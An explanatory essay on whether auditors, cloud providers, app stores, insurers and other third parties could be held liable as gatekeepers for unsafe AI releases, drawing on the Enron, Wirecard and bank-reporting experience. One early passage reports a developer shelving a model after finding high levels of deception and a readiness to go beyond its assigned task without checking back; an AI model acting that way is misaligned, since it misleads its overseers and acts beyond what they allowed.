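# Making auditors, insurers, cloud providers and other third parties liable for unsafe AI releases

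## What a gatekeeper is, and who could be one for AI

Gatekeeper liability makes a third party legally responsible for harm done by its client if the third party could have prevented the harm and didn't. The idea developed in American corporate law, with accountants, lawyers and the banks that sell new shares to the public as the gatekeepers. Legal scholars have recently begun to ask whether it would work when the client is a company that builds and sells AI.

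A developer is a company that builds an AI model, and a deployer is a company that uses one in a product or service. In most cases each decides for itself whether the system is safe enough to release, and each knows far more about it than the people it might hurt. Patients and regulators tend to learn of a fault after it has caused harm, and a rejected job applicant may never find out that software made the decision.

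Sometimes an AI company decides on its own not to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. But a less patient rival with the same test results could have gone ahead, and might have profited. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, careful developers bear the cost of safety work, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money.

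Almost all AI developers depend on third parties. They rent computing power, take legal advice, buy insurance, raise money, and often sell through another company's platform. Any of these third parties could in principle refuse to work with them.

### The narrow definition and the wide one

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the idea its standard form. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, and it sets conditions for using it. These parties neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it. The power to refuse distinguishes a gatekeeper from a whistleblower, who passes on information and may be unable to stop the misconduct.

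Later writers have used the term in both narrow and broad senses. John Coffee of Columbia Law School prefers a narrow one. His *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (2019) distinguishes a person who merely holds a veto from a "reputational intermediary", a repeat player who vouches to investors for a company that has more reason to deceive them than the intermediary has. Auditors are the main example, and he also includes securities analysts and credit rating agencies. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, uses the same definition but notes that many scholars use a broader one. He also reports a suggestion by Ronald Gilson, another corporate lawyer, that "gatekeeper" and "reputational intermediary" may mean entirely different things.

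Assaf Hamdani defined gatekeepers most broadly. In a 2003 article that Langenbucher (2026) quotes in *AI Gatekeepers*, he included anyone who sells a product or service that clients need to enter a market or carry on an activity. This covers internet service providers, handgun manufacturers, and shops that sell radar detectors.

For AI the wide definition is the better starting point, because the narrow one depends on an audience. Coffee's auditor speaks to investors, who rely on the accounts when they buy. Someone who follows bad advice from a medical chatbot has usually read no audit report, and a company that rents out computers vouches for nothing at all. Cutting off the computers might stop the release all the same. So a gatekeeper, for AI, is an outside party that can prevent a client's misconduct by withholding a service, approval or product the client needs. (EU competition law uses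 the same word for very large online platforms that stand between businesses and their customers, which is a different idea.)

The wide definition covers almost any supplier, including the electricity company, so it can only list candidates for liability and cannot determine which of them ought to be liable. Langenbucher herself uses "AI-gatekeepers" much more narrowly, for private actors that monitor compliance for providers or users of AI. Her three groups are established firms such as auditors and law firms, specialist start-ups, and bodies with public accreditation. Cloud providers, app stores and insurers fall outside them.

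### The reputational bond

The narrow version does explain why a gatekeeper might do its job without a law forcing it to. Coffee's *Understanding Enron*, an article on the energy company whose collapse discredited its auditor, describes these professionals as pledging their reputations to support information that investors cannot easily check. The reputation works like a bond, which the gatekeeper forfeits if its word turns out to be worthless.

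Suppose an auditing firm has 200 clients, each worth $100,000 a year in profit, and one of them offers $2 million for approval of false accounts. If the fraud comes out, half the firm's clients will leave for five years. That would cost the firm 100 × $100,000 × 5, or $50 million, so taking the money pays only if the chance of exposure is below 4 per cent ($2 million divided by $50 million). A firm with many clients therefore has little reason to risk its reputation for one of them. In a 1990 case, *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, the American judge Frank Easterbrook went further and concluded that an accountant would be irrational to join in a client's fraud.

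Coffee replies that this sort of irrationality seems increasingly common, partly because auditors serve investors but management hires them. Partnoy argues that even a rational firm will use up its reputation, which is one asset among several, whenever doing so earns more than it costs. Langenbucher's survey of the literature mentions other cases where reputation may not restrain gatekeepers: markets cannot observe the failure even afterwards, a single client's fees outweigh everything else, or individuals inside a firm gain from pleasing management whatever happens to the firm's reputation.

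The bond is weakest for newcomers, which matters a good deal here. If the imaginary auditor had six clients instead of 200, losing all of them for five years would cost it $3 million, and the same $2 million offer would be worth taking unless the chance of exposure were above two in three. McLennan and Park reach a bleaker result in a formal model with two types of auditor. The reputable ones charge more and turn down bribes to protect their reputations. The others accept bribes because they could never earn a good reputation, even by consistently refusing.

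Many AI auditors are start-ups, and Langenbucher's own summary of *AI Gatekeepers* concludes that they have no reputational capital to pledge and therefore a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates. Firms that audit the most capable models may still have this problem as they become established, because so few companies train such models that even an auditor of all of them would have closer to six clients than 200. A large accounting firm that moves into AI already has a reputation to pledge, though it earned that reputation by checking accounts.

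### Who pays, and on what grounds

Where reputation fails, the law can add several threats of its own. Suppose a phone app that answers medical questions tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a drug. A small company sells the app, which runs on a model that a larger developer trained and an auditor approved a month earlier.

Primary liability is the liability of the wrongdoers themselves, here the app company, the developer or both. In the EU, for instance, a revised directive on product liability puts an AI system's provider in the position of a manufacturer whose product has hurt someone, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes. A claim against the auditor would be third-party liability, in which one party answers for another's wrong. Under the old doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), employers are liable for what their employees do. *The Revival of Respondeat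 Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) disputes the common belief that companies can escape third-party liability by handing work to contractors and subsidiaries. The auditor's position is more unusual than the employer's because the auditor does not control the developer and could only have refused its approval.

Under negligence, the auditor is liable only if the injured user shows that it failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test that a competent auditor would have run. Under strict liability, the auditor is liable however careful it was. Partnoy sees an advantage in strict liability because courts need no costly inquiry into whether a gatekeeper met an inexact standard of conduct, and the standard for a competent AI audit is unusually inexact. Critics respond that strict liability has its own problems, and the debate remains unresolved.

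Knowledge-based liability, which lawyers call aiding and abetting, is much less demanding for the auditor, which pays only if it knew of the wrong and helped. American courts extend this slightly. Laby (2006) notes in *Differentiating Gatekeepers* that an accountant who recklessly disregards a fraud can also be liable. He adds that since a 1994 Supreme Court ruling, private plaintiffs cannot bring aiding-and-abetting claims under the main federal provision against securities fraud, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, can.

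Regulators can penalize a gatekeeper even if no victim goes to court. In September 2023 the SEC filed a complaint against Prager Metis, a former auditor of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to Selendy Gay's *Crypto Gatekeepers May Be The Next Front Of Enforcement* (2024), the SEC charged the firm with breaking the rules on auditor independence and with aiding and abetting its clients' violations. Independence is the auditor's own duty, so a regulator can pursue a breach whether or not anyone lost money. Investors in FTX sued the firm separately.

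Statutory immunity works the other way, by barring suits against a party altogether. The best-known example is Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online companies from many suits over third-party content. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2021) stresses that the result is uneven, since a physical business that behaves in exactly the same way has no such protection. Spier and Van Loo, in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, write that technology platforms "almost entirely escape liability" for the bad actors who use them. An immunity that broad would defeat any of the other rules, so anyone drafting a gatekeeper law for AI has to check for one first.

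### One release, from training to user

Many outside parties are involved before the medical app reaches its users. The developer first trains the model, often on machines rented from a cloud provider. The provider knows the customer, the size of the job and the bill, but does not ordinarily look at what the model is learning. A developer with its own data centre does not need a cloud provider for training.

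An auditor may then examine the model, and lawyers will draft the terms of use and advise on what the company must disclose. If the app counts as a medical device that already needs outside assessment under EU product law, a certification body has to approve it, and the EU's AI Act extends that assessment to the AI rules. Insurers also get involved around this point, for companies that can get cover. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and if insurers refuse every developer alike, no developer has a reason to be more careful as a result. If either company sells shares to the public, an underwriter (the bank that markets the offering) investigates it beforehand, though this may happen years before or after the release that does the harm.

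Then the app company submits its product to an app store, and the user downloads it once the store approves it. The EU AI Act, whose definitions *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses to sort incidents, defines a provider as whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name. The app company therefore looks like a provider, even though it did not train the model, and the model's maker is an upstream provider. A person who uses the app privately is not a deployer.

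Seven candidates for the role of gatekeeper come out of this journey.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can withhold | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI auditor | Whatever the contract opens up: the model, test results, internal records | A favourable report | The developer or deployer under audit |
| Certification body | Technical documents and quality controls, set against a legal standard | A certificate, which some products need before sale | The company that applies |
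| Cloud provider | The customer's identity, computing use and bills; rarely the content of the work | Computing power and hosting | The developer or deployer, as a customer |
| App store | The finished app and complaints about it; seldom the model behind it | A listing, and so access to phone users | The app's seller, through fees and commission |
| Insurer | Answers on the application, past claims, any audit it insists on | Cover, or cover at an affordable price | The insured company, through premiums |
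| Lawyer | Confidential documents and plans, so far as the client shares them | A legal opinion, or further representation | The client |
| Underwriter | Accounts, contracts and management, before a share offering | Its name and its sales force | The company selling shares, out of the proceeds |

In every row, the party that pays the gatekeeper is the one it might have to refuse. How much this matters depends on which side can more easily walk away. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) gives the example of Facebook, which the American consumer regulator ordered to hire an outside auditor for its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign off, and Facebook could have responded by hiring another auditor. An app developer that Facebook cuts off can't replace Facebook so easily. By that measure, the cloud provider and the app store are the strongest candidates, at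 least against small companies, but they also see the least of what a model can do.

A lawyer may see a great deal, but their job is to advance the client's interests. Laby calls such gatekeepers "dependent" and contrasts them with auditors, who are supposed to be neutral. Underwriters share features of both. Drawing on social psychology, he argues that dependent gatekeepers are unconsciously biased when they judge their clients, so even honest ones will tend to miss problems.

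Timing further limits who can be a gatekeeper. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it, and a gatekeeper who refuses afterward can't get the weights back. Some dangers also arise before release. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as in users' hands, and a model that staff use internally doesn't go through an app store. If the company also owns its computers, there may be no outsider who can refuse anything.

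## Deciding whether a third party should be responsible, and for what

A gatekeeper costs money even when it does its job well. Careful developers pay for checks they didn't need, releases take longer, and every lawsuit has one more defendant. So a third party should not be liable for failing to refuse a developer just because it could have. Kraakman set out four conditions that a case should meet before liability is imposed.

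A third party should be liable as a gatekeeper only if the misconduct is serious and the penalties a state can practicably use against the wrongdoer are too weak to deter it. The gatekeeper's private incentives to stop the misconduct, such as protecting its reputation, must be missing or inadequate. It must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer objects or can take its business elsewhere. Legal rules must also be able to get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

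Few advocates can prove that their proposals meet all of these conditions. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), Tuch supports a new duty for gatekeepers but concedes that the conditions are numerous, complex and hard to establish. Someone drafting a rule for AI will mostly have to argue that it plausibly meets them.

### The company that cannot pay

When penalties fail, the usual reason is that the wrongdoer is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it can cause. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and $2 million of extra testing would remove that risk. The expected loss (the loss multiplied by its chance) is $10 million, so the testing is well worth doing. But a court can't take more than the company has, however high it sets the damages. The company's own expected loss is therefore 1 per cent of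 $50 million, or $500,000, and it won't spend $2 million to avoid that.

If a wealthy cloud provider were liable for whatever the company can't pay, its expected cost would be 1 per cent of $950 million, or $9.5 million, and it would have good reason to withhold its computers until someone had done the testing. The gatekeeper's wealth matters a lot. Making an audit start-up worth $5 million liable instead would raise the amount at stake from $50 million to only $55 million, and the testing would still not be worth its cost. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, lists the gatekeeper's assets and expertise, relative to the wrongdoer's, among the factors that decide whether gatekeeper liability works.

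Prison is the traditional penalty for people who can't pay. The economists Polinsky and Shavell, whose work Kraakman's survey covers, favour criminal penalties for employees partly for this reason. Such penalties suit deliberate fraud better than a failure to test a chatbot enough.

### Two developers

The company behind the medical app easily meets the condition about penalties. If its app gives 2,000 users a dangerous dose and the average claim is $500,000, the loss is $1 billion, but the company is worth only $50 million. Private incentives also look weak. Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, argued that certifiers could discipline themselves by promising to follow fixed procedures and accepting penalties if they broke the promise. But this depends on contracts linking everyone in the market, and a patient has no contract with the firm that tested the app or the one that hosts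 it.

The developer of the underlying model could stop the release more reliably than a voluntary auditor could. The company could replace the auditor, just as Facebook could have. Replacing the developer, which can cut off the app's access to the model, would be harder, although a rival model or a downloadable one might do. The large developer is therefore a gatekeeper in its own right. It is less clear what the developer could find out at reasonable cost, since it knows its model well but may hardly know the app.

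Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, discuss almost the same example, in which a system produces plausible but false medical information. They start from the tort principle of the least-cost avoider, which places liability on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. The developer could have trained the system to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have been cheapest, but they lean towards holding developers and deployers liable for unpredictable failures like this one, and users liable for deliberate misuse.

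The case for a gatekeeper here is decent, and either the app store or the developer of the underlying model would be a better choice than an auditor.

A frontier developer (one that trains the most capable models) worth $500 billion, by contrast, can pay for a $1 billion loss in full, so it already has enough reason to spend the $2 million. Kraakman's survey concludes that it is better for well-funded wrongdoers to bear liability themselves. It also reports the liability scholar Alan Sykes's warning that adding a second defendant who can't monitor the first may reduce safety, because the first then expects to pay less.

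There are exceptions. A $5 trillion loss would make even this developer judgment-proof, since it could pay only a tenth. Damages also require someone to sue and a harm that a court can trace, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that many AI harms involve anonymous or foreign actors, or are so diffuse that no single defendant is responsible. When a company is close to failure, the threat of corporate damages may do little to deter managers who expect to lose their jobs anyway. Kraakman's survey attributes this argument to Arlen and Carney, who made it about securities fraud, but it applies just as well to a struggling AI company with one big release left.

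A third party might be worth a great deal when losses are this extreme. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 trillion is an expected loss of $5 billion, and even a very expensive audit costs less. It is much less clear that an audit would find the danger. Langenbucher notes that accounting rules leave management so much discretion that auditors are not always the party that can prevent a wrong most cheaply, and an AI developer probably has more discretion over its safety tests than a finance director has over the accounts.

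The auditor would also have to be one the developer couldn't avoid. According to Kraakman's survey, in cases of deliberate misconduct much depends on how easily the wrongdoer can contract around honest gatekeepers. Closing that route can take decades, as it did with the stock exchanges. In the early 1900s the New York Stock Exchange handled only a fraction of trades even in New York, because most dealing went on in brokers' offices, coffee houses and the street. Federal law did not require every broker to register until 1983, according to *The New Gatekeepers*. A gatekeeper for frontier developers therefore makes sense mainly if it is compulsory and its remit is limited to losses the developer could not pay for.

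### Alternatives to a gatekeeper

Holding only the developer liable is the simplest rule, and gatekeeper liability has to work better than that to be justified. Some also object to gatekeeper liability on moral grounds. *Beware of the Watchdog*, an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, criticizes targeting intermediaries instead of the primary wrongdoer. Developer-only liability is probably the best rule when the developer is rich and the harm is traceable. It isn't the best rule for the app company unless the law also makes the company hold more assets or buy insurance, and if the company buys insurance, the insurer becomes a gatekeeper.

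Under licensing, the state itself is the gatekeeper. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is most valuable when a harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for anyone to respond, as in the extreme cases above. But regulators must predict the harm, and they may write rules that are too broad. They also need legal authority, technical expertise and a budget.

*The New Gatekeepers* gives discouraging figures on how few staff regulators have compared with the companies they oversee. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, had about 1,100 employees in total when Facebook was hiring thousands of people to review compliance. The regulator of consumer finance had 416 people to examine Goldman Sachs, Citibank and many other large banks, while Goldman Sachs alone had about 950 in compliance.

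There is some measured evidence that public inspection works. One study that Van Loo cites found that more frequent inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency cut factory pollution by about 3 per cent. He admits that there is no comparable research on large companies acting as enforcers.

Whistleblower rewards are cheaper than either. Since 2010 the SEC has paid informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in larger cases. Rewards have an advantage against judgment-proof companies because a $50 million penalty may be too small to deter the company, but a tenth of it, $5 million, is a lot of money to an employee. However, a reward requires a violation, so it does nothing about a dangerous release that breaks no rule. A complaint can also stop a release only if someone with authority reads it in time. Rewards work best as a supplement, particularly for checking whether a company's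 internal practice matches its public promises.

### Companies that must police other companies

American regulators have already gone a long way towards making private companies police other businesses. The FTC ordered Facebook to oversee the security practices of outside companies that handled its users' data. BP must audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and American Express must monitor the independent call centres and debt collectors it uses. Van Loo calls such companies "enforcer-firms". They write contracts that let them inspect the other business, and when they find a violation they must pressure or punish the offender.

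The main advantage large companies have in policing their suppliers is information. A company that deals with a supplier every day learns things that an inspector would have to travel to find out. The regulator also already supervises the large company, so it has no new category of firm to oversee. Van Loo suggests that the realistic alternative is often no direct oversight of the smaller firms.

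The results so far are mixed. Facebook described an extensive programme to the FTC, with questionnaires for outside companies and security audits of the riskier ones. Some audits tested whether an app had deleted personal data when users asked. The programme did not stop Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, from getting the data of millions of users. Part of the problem was that the FTC's 2012 order left Facebook's responsibilities vague. In 2018, Facebook's auditor described what the company required of app developers by referring to Facebook's own published policies.

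Enforcement can also be for show. In one FTC case, a health care company sent a telemarketer written reprimands for misconduct, but its representative then reassured the telemarketer that the point was that "nobody can say that I never told them lol". If a dozen companies use the same supplier, each may assume that one of the others is checking it.

A supplier may also hide information that a monitor needs if the monitor could use it to copy the product. Van Loo mentions Amazon's reputation for studying outside businesses before taking their work in-house. An app company has the same reason to hide information from a model supplier that also sells apps. Van Loo adds that American regulators expect banks to monitor their vendors, but banks have found this extremely difficult with vendors of AI services such as chatbots and fraud detection.

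### Refuse, repair or report

The Facebook order shows why a rule should specify what the gatekeeper must do when it finds a problem, such as refuse service, insist on repairs, or report to an authority.

Kraakman distinguishes third parties by their relationship with the client. A "bouncer" decides whether to let someone in, and then its job is over. A "chaperone" has a continuing relationship with the client and can detect and disrupt misconduct as it happens. An app store that reviews a product once before listing it is a bouncer, while a bank that works on a share offering for months is closer to a chaperone.

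A gatekeeper acting as a bouncer works mainly by refusing service, which is easy to verify because it either supplied the service or didn't. But refusal is crude because it can't target a single fault. If a medical app mishandles children's doses, that is a reason to switch off that function and hardly a reason to withdraw the whole product from adults who rely on it. A refused client can also go to another firm, which may not learn why the first one declined.

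A duty to require repairs would suit the app better. The gatekeeper could make its approval conditional on blocking certain answers, then test again. It would have to act as a chaperone and keep checking after launch, because developers update models and app companies rewrite instructions, so an approval from March may be out of date by June. But chaperoning costs more, and a gatekeeper that helped design a repair will find it harder to admit later that the repair failed.

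Reporting is useful where the other two fail, because the information reaches an authority even if the client leaves. It makes the gatekeeper more like a whistleblower, and one firm can fill both roles. But a party that is liable for what it knows may do better by not looking. Kraakman's survey credits this point to Jennifer Arlen, who made it about companies that monitor their own employees. The survey suggests remedies that would also apply to third parties, such as a separate duty to take reasonable steps to monitor, or a privilege that prevents others from using the findings against the monitor. A law that only requires AI auditors to report what they happen to notice would give them a reason to look less carefully.

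### What happened with bank reports

Banks have the longest experience with a reporting duty. An American bank that suspects money laundering must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, but it doesn't have to prove anything. The law protects the bank from being sued by the customer over the report and forbids it from telling the customer about it.

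*Collaborative Gatekeepers*, by Gadinis and Colby Mangels, proposes extending the idea by requiring law firms, accountants and investment banks to report their suspicions about clients to regulators, on top of their existing liability. A duty like this can change behaviour. The article reports that JPMorgan hired 8,000 people in 2014 to improve its compliance with money-laundering law, after a $2.6 billion penalty connected with its failure to spot Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Penalties have stayed high since. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* describes fines of about $3 billion against TD Bank, in part for wilfully failing to report $1.5 billion of transactions.

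It is harder to tell whether the reports are useful. The ABA Banking Journal (2016) quotes Jennifer Shasky Calvery, who had directed the Treasury network, saying at an awards ceremony that the cases honoured there would probably never have come to light without information from financial institutions. Those cases were successes, however, so they don't show how useful the reports are in general. The same article put the volume at nearly two million reports a year and warned that poor ones make it harder to pick out the truly suspicious. According to Hardy's *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, looked at reporting in several countries and was much less impressed.

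Baer (2017), who ran a bank trade association, explained to Congress that bank examiners grade the banks, but the rules don't let examiners know which reports helped the police. So they count what they can see: computer alerts, reports filed and compliance staff hired. Baer spoke for an industry that wants a lighter burden, but the incentive he describes is real enough. Tax investigators seem to want something different. Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* advises banks that investigators want to know where to begin and don't expect the bank to do a full investigation.

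The economist Előd Takáts gave a more general explanation in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank monitors transactions, and the government uses the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. The government fines the bank if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. With no fine, the bank has no reason to report anything. As the fine rises, the bank reports less and less suspicious transactions until it reports everything, and the reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate.

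Suppose, for illustration, that a report costs a bank $200 to prepare and the bank expects to pay $1,000 for each case of money laundering it misses. It will report any transaction with more than a 20 per cent chance of being criminal. Say it reports 50 out of 1,000 transactions, 20 of those 50 are real cases, and investigators have time to check 50 reports. They will find all 20. If the expected penalty rises to $1 million, the bank will report any transaction with a chance above 0.02 per cent. That may be all 1,000 transactions, including 22 real cases. Investigators who check 50 of those reports at random will find about one real case.

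Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report, to give banks a reason to be selective. Neither remedy appeals to legislators after a scandal. His argument shows that a heavy penalty for failing to report needs to be balanced by some cost for reporting, not that reporting duties are useless.

How much of this applies to AI depends on which gatekeeper has the duty. Very few companies train frontier models, so their auditors would write few reports, and an agency could read every one. A cloud provider or app store with a huge number of customers is in a similar position to a bank. For these companies, a vague trigger like "suspicion" would be riskier than a list of specific events, such as the release of a model that failed the developer's own safety test. Short deadlines, like the 72-hour referral duty in the American FRONTIER Act, leave less time to decide which cases are worth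 reporting.

Tuch's main addition to the Gadinis and Mangels plan addresses the opposite failure, in which gatekeepers don't report a problem because none of them suspects one. Several gatekeepers usually work on one large transaction, and each sees only its own part, so he would encourage them to share information. The same failure could easily happen with an AI release. A cloud provider might notice that a customer's computing use has tripled, and an auditor might know that the model it approved was a small one, but neither would have anything to report until they talked to each other.

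## What went wrong with auditors at Enron and after

A gatekeeper can also see a problem and approve the client anyway. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited the Houston energy company Enron for 16 years when Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff knew about many of the transactions that brought Enron down, and at least one employee had objected.

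### What Andersen saw and approved

Enron wanted to borrow and invest without showing the debts and losses in its accounts. Under the accounting rules of the time, it could leave a partnership off its balance sheet if an outside investor controlled the partnership and put in at least 3 per cent of the capital. In 1997 Enron used a partnership called Chewco to buy out the other investor in a joint venture, but about half of the supposedly outside money depended on cash that Enron had set aside. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, Chewco and the joint venture added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000. Andersen, Enron's auditor, maintained that Enron had hidden the agreement to set aside the cash. If so, the audit failed at a basic step, getting evidence from someone other than the client.

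Andersen knew that Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran the LJM partnerships while they did business with Enron. Enron's directors had waived the company's conflict-of-interest rules to allow it. Enron did more than 20 deals with the partnerships in two years, and Fastow made at least $30 million from them, according to the Powers report, which a committee of Enron's board published in February 2002.

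In 2000 Enron helped set up four vehicles called the Raptors, which were supposed to cover its losses on investments. The Raptors would pay mainly with Enron's own shares, so the protection lasted only while Enron's share price held up. The Powers committee calculated that the Raptors had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's results in little more than a year. Andersen, the auditor, was checking accounting it had helped to design, and the committee found that it had billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, on top of its audit fees.

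As a safeguard, Andersen had a group of technical experts whom audit teams were supposed to consult on hard questions. Carl Bass, one of them, objected to the accounting for the Raptors. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's business. A month earlier, senior partners had met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client.

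Outside checks also failed. The SEC had not fully reviewed any Enron annual report after the one for 1997. The big accounting firms inspected each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report, which Andersen announced a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

In October 2001, as the SEC began asking questions, an Andersen lawyer reminded the Enron team of the firm's policy on destroying documents. David Duncan, the partner in charge, told his staff to follow it, and they shredded papers until the day after the SEC's subpoena arrived in November. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The firm gave up auditing public companies that August, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. Almost nothing was left of the firm by 2005, when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had not told the jury that it must find conscious wrongdoing.

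### Why reputation did not stop Andersen

Andersen eventually lost its reputation, and that loss was far larger than the fees Enron paid. Those fees were $52 million in 2000, about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. By Judge Easterbrook's reasoning, no firm would have risked its reputation for one client's fees.

The people who made the decisions had different incentives from the firm as a whole. Duncan's career depended on Enron, so losing the client would have hurt him immediately, whereas a scandal was only a possibility and all the partners would share the losses. An accounting firm can set partners' pay to correct for this, but a partner's pay usually rises with the fees they bring in.

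Consulting increased the pressure. Of the $52 million, $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for other services. Coffee points out that a company that sacks its auditor has to announce the change, which invites questions from investors and the SEC, but it can reward or punish the auditor by adding or cutting consulting work without anyone noticing. Coffee also cites a newspaper survey of the 100 largest companies in the Chicago area, which on average paid their auditors about three times as much for other services as for the audit.

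A gatekeeper may want two reputations. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Eckstein and Shapira 2024) describes outside compliance advisers who want investors and prosecutors to think them diligent and the managers who hire them to think them lenient. Managers benefit from both reputations, because an adviser known for integrity earns the company credit with prosecutors. Eckstein and Shapira think compliance advisers can keep up both reputations more easily than auditors can, since outsiders find it much harder to learn who was to blame for a compliance failure. AI safety audits are probably more like compliance advice in this respect.

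The stock market boom of the late 1990s weakened the bond further. Managers with large share options gained a great deal from a higher share price, and investors who were making money cared little about audit quality. Langenbucher notes that the value of a gatekeeper's reputation can be volatile when markets are euphoric. Andersen had also learned that a failed audit could cost it little. In June 2001 it paid the SEC $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Andersen had billed the company's headquarters about $19 million from 1991 to 1997.

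### The law that protected auditors

American courts limited auditors' liability long before Enron. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had approved the accounts of an insolvent rubber importer, missing more than $700,000 of invented sales. The firm supplied 32 copies of its certificate, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. One lender, Ultramares, lost its money and sued. Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, let Ultramares sue for fraud but rejected its negligence claim, because allowing it would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

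States later took different positions. New York has stayed close to Cardozo's rule and requires a near-contractual relationship between the auditor and the person suing. Many states allow claims by a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on its work, and a few have allowed claims by anyone whose reliance the auditor could have foreseen.

Most shareholders who lose money in a fraud use federal law instead. Its main provision requires proof that the auditor meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless, though buyers in a public share offering have an easier claim. Three changes in the 1990s and after further restricted suits under that main provision.

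*Central Bank of Denver*, the 1994 Supreme Court ruling that ended private aiding-and-abetting claims, involved a gatekeeper. The bank was trustee for a bond issue and had been warned that the land securing the bonds might have lost value. It agreed to delay an independent review until after the bond sale, and the borrower then defaulted. The Court held five to four that the bondholders could not sue the bank for aiding and abetting.

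A year later Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Investors now had to set out facts that strongly suggested bad intent before they could demand documents from the defendant. The act also limited what an auditor pays when its client is bankrupt. Previously, an auditor that a jury found 10 per cent responsible for a $1 billion loss could have owed investors the whole sum. Under the act it usually owes $100 million, plus up to $50 million more if others cannot pay, unless it knowingly broke the law. The SEC found that only six of the 105 class actions investors filed in the first year under the new rules named an accounting firm.

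Eckstein and Shapira point out that under pleading rules of this kind, investors need internal documents to show what a gatekeeper knew, but the managers who hold those documents don't want the gatekeeper taken to court.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law again after Enron. In *Stoneridge* (2008), a cable television company had inflated its revenue by overpaying two suppliers, which returned the money by buying advertising from it. The Court held that investors could not sue the suppliers because they had not relied on anything the suppliers did. In *Janus* (2011), it held that only the person with final authority over a statement "makes" it, so a fund manager that helped draft a fund's prospectus was not liable for its contents. Under that rule, an auditor still makes the statements in its own signed opinion but not those in the client's accounts.

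Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion, nearly all of it from banks that settled. Andersen paid $72.5 million. Once its clients had left, it had little money to pay damages, much like the judgment-proof companies it was supposed to keep honest.

### What Congress changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 dealt mainly with the supervision and independence of auditors. It replaced audit firms' inspections of each other with inspections by a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest firms every year and can fine or bar auditors. Audited companies fund it through a compulsory fee. The act also banned auditors from selling several services to audit clients, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and paying the auditor, and made lead partners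 hand over a client after five years.

The act also made it a crime to destroy documents in order to obstruct a federal investigation, with up to 20 years in prison, and required auditors to examine the client's internal controls. But it left *Central Bank* and the 1995 act in place. Its main gift to investors was more time to sue, up to five years after the fraud. (Its new duties for lawyers are a separate matter.)

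During its regular inspections in 2023, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But two decades after the reform, 46 per cent is still high for gatekeepers who are among the most closely supervised in the world.

### Wirecard and EY

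Germany had a similar scandal in 2020 at Wirecard, an electronic payments processor in the country's main share index. EY, one of the four big firms left after Andersen's collapse, had audited Wirecard since 2009 and gave its accounts clean opinions for every year from 2014 to 2018.

*Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, describes how EY nearly refused Wirecard a clean audit opinion. On 16 March 2017, EY told Wirecard that revenue booked in 2015 and 2016 lacked proper evidence and that it might have to qualify its opinion. It repeated the threat on 29 March but gave a clean opinion on 5 April. The German parliament's committee of inquiry, which also drew on a special investigator's reports, wrote that it could not understand how EY could have done so based on the documents. Wirecard had also hired EY in 2016 for a forensic investigation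 into its purchase of three Indian companies, allegedly at inflated prices. The investigation ended in 2018 because Wirecard's management board wanted it to.

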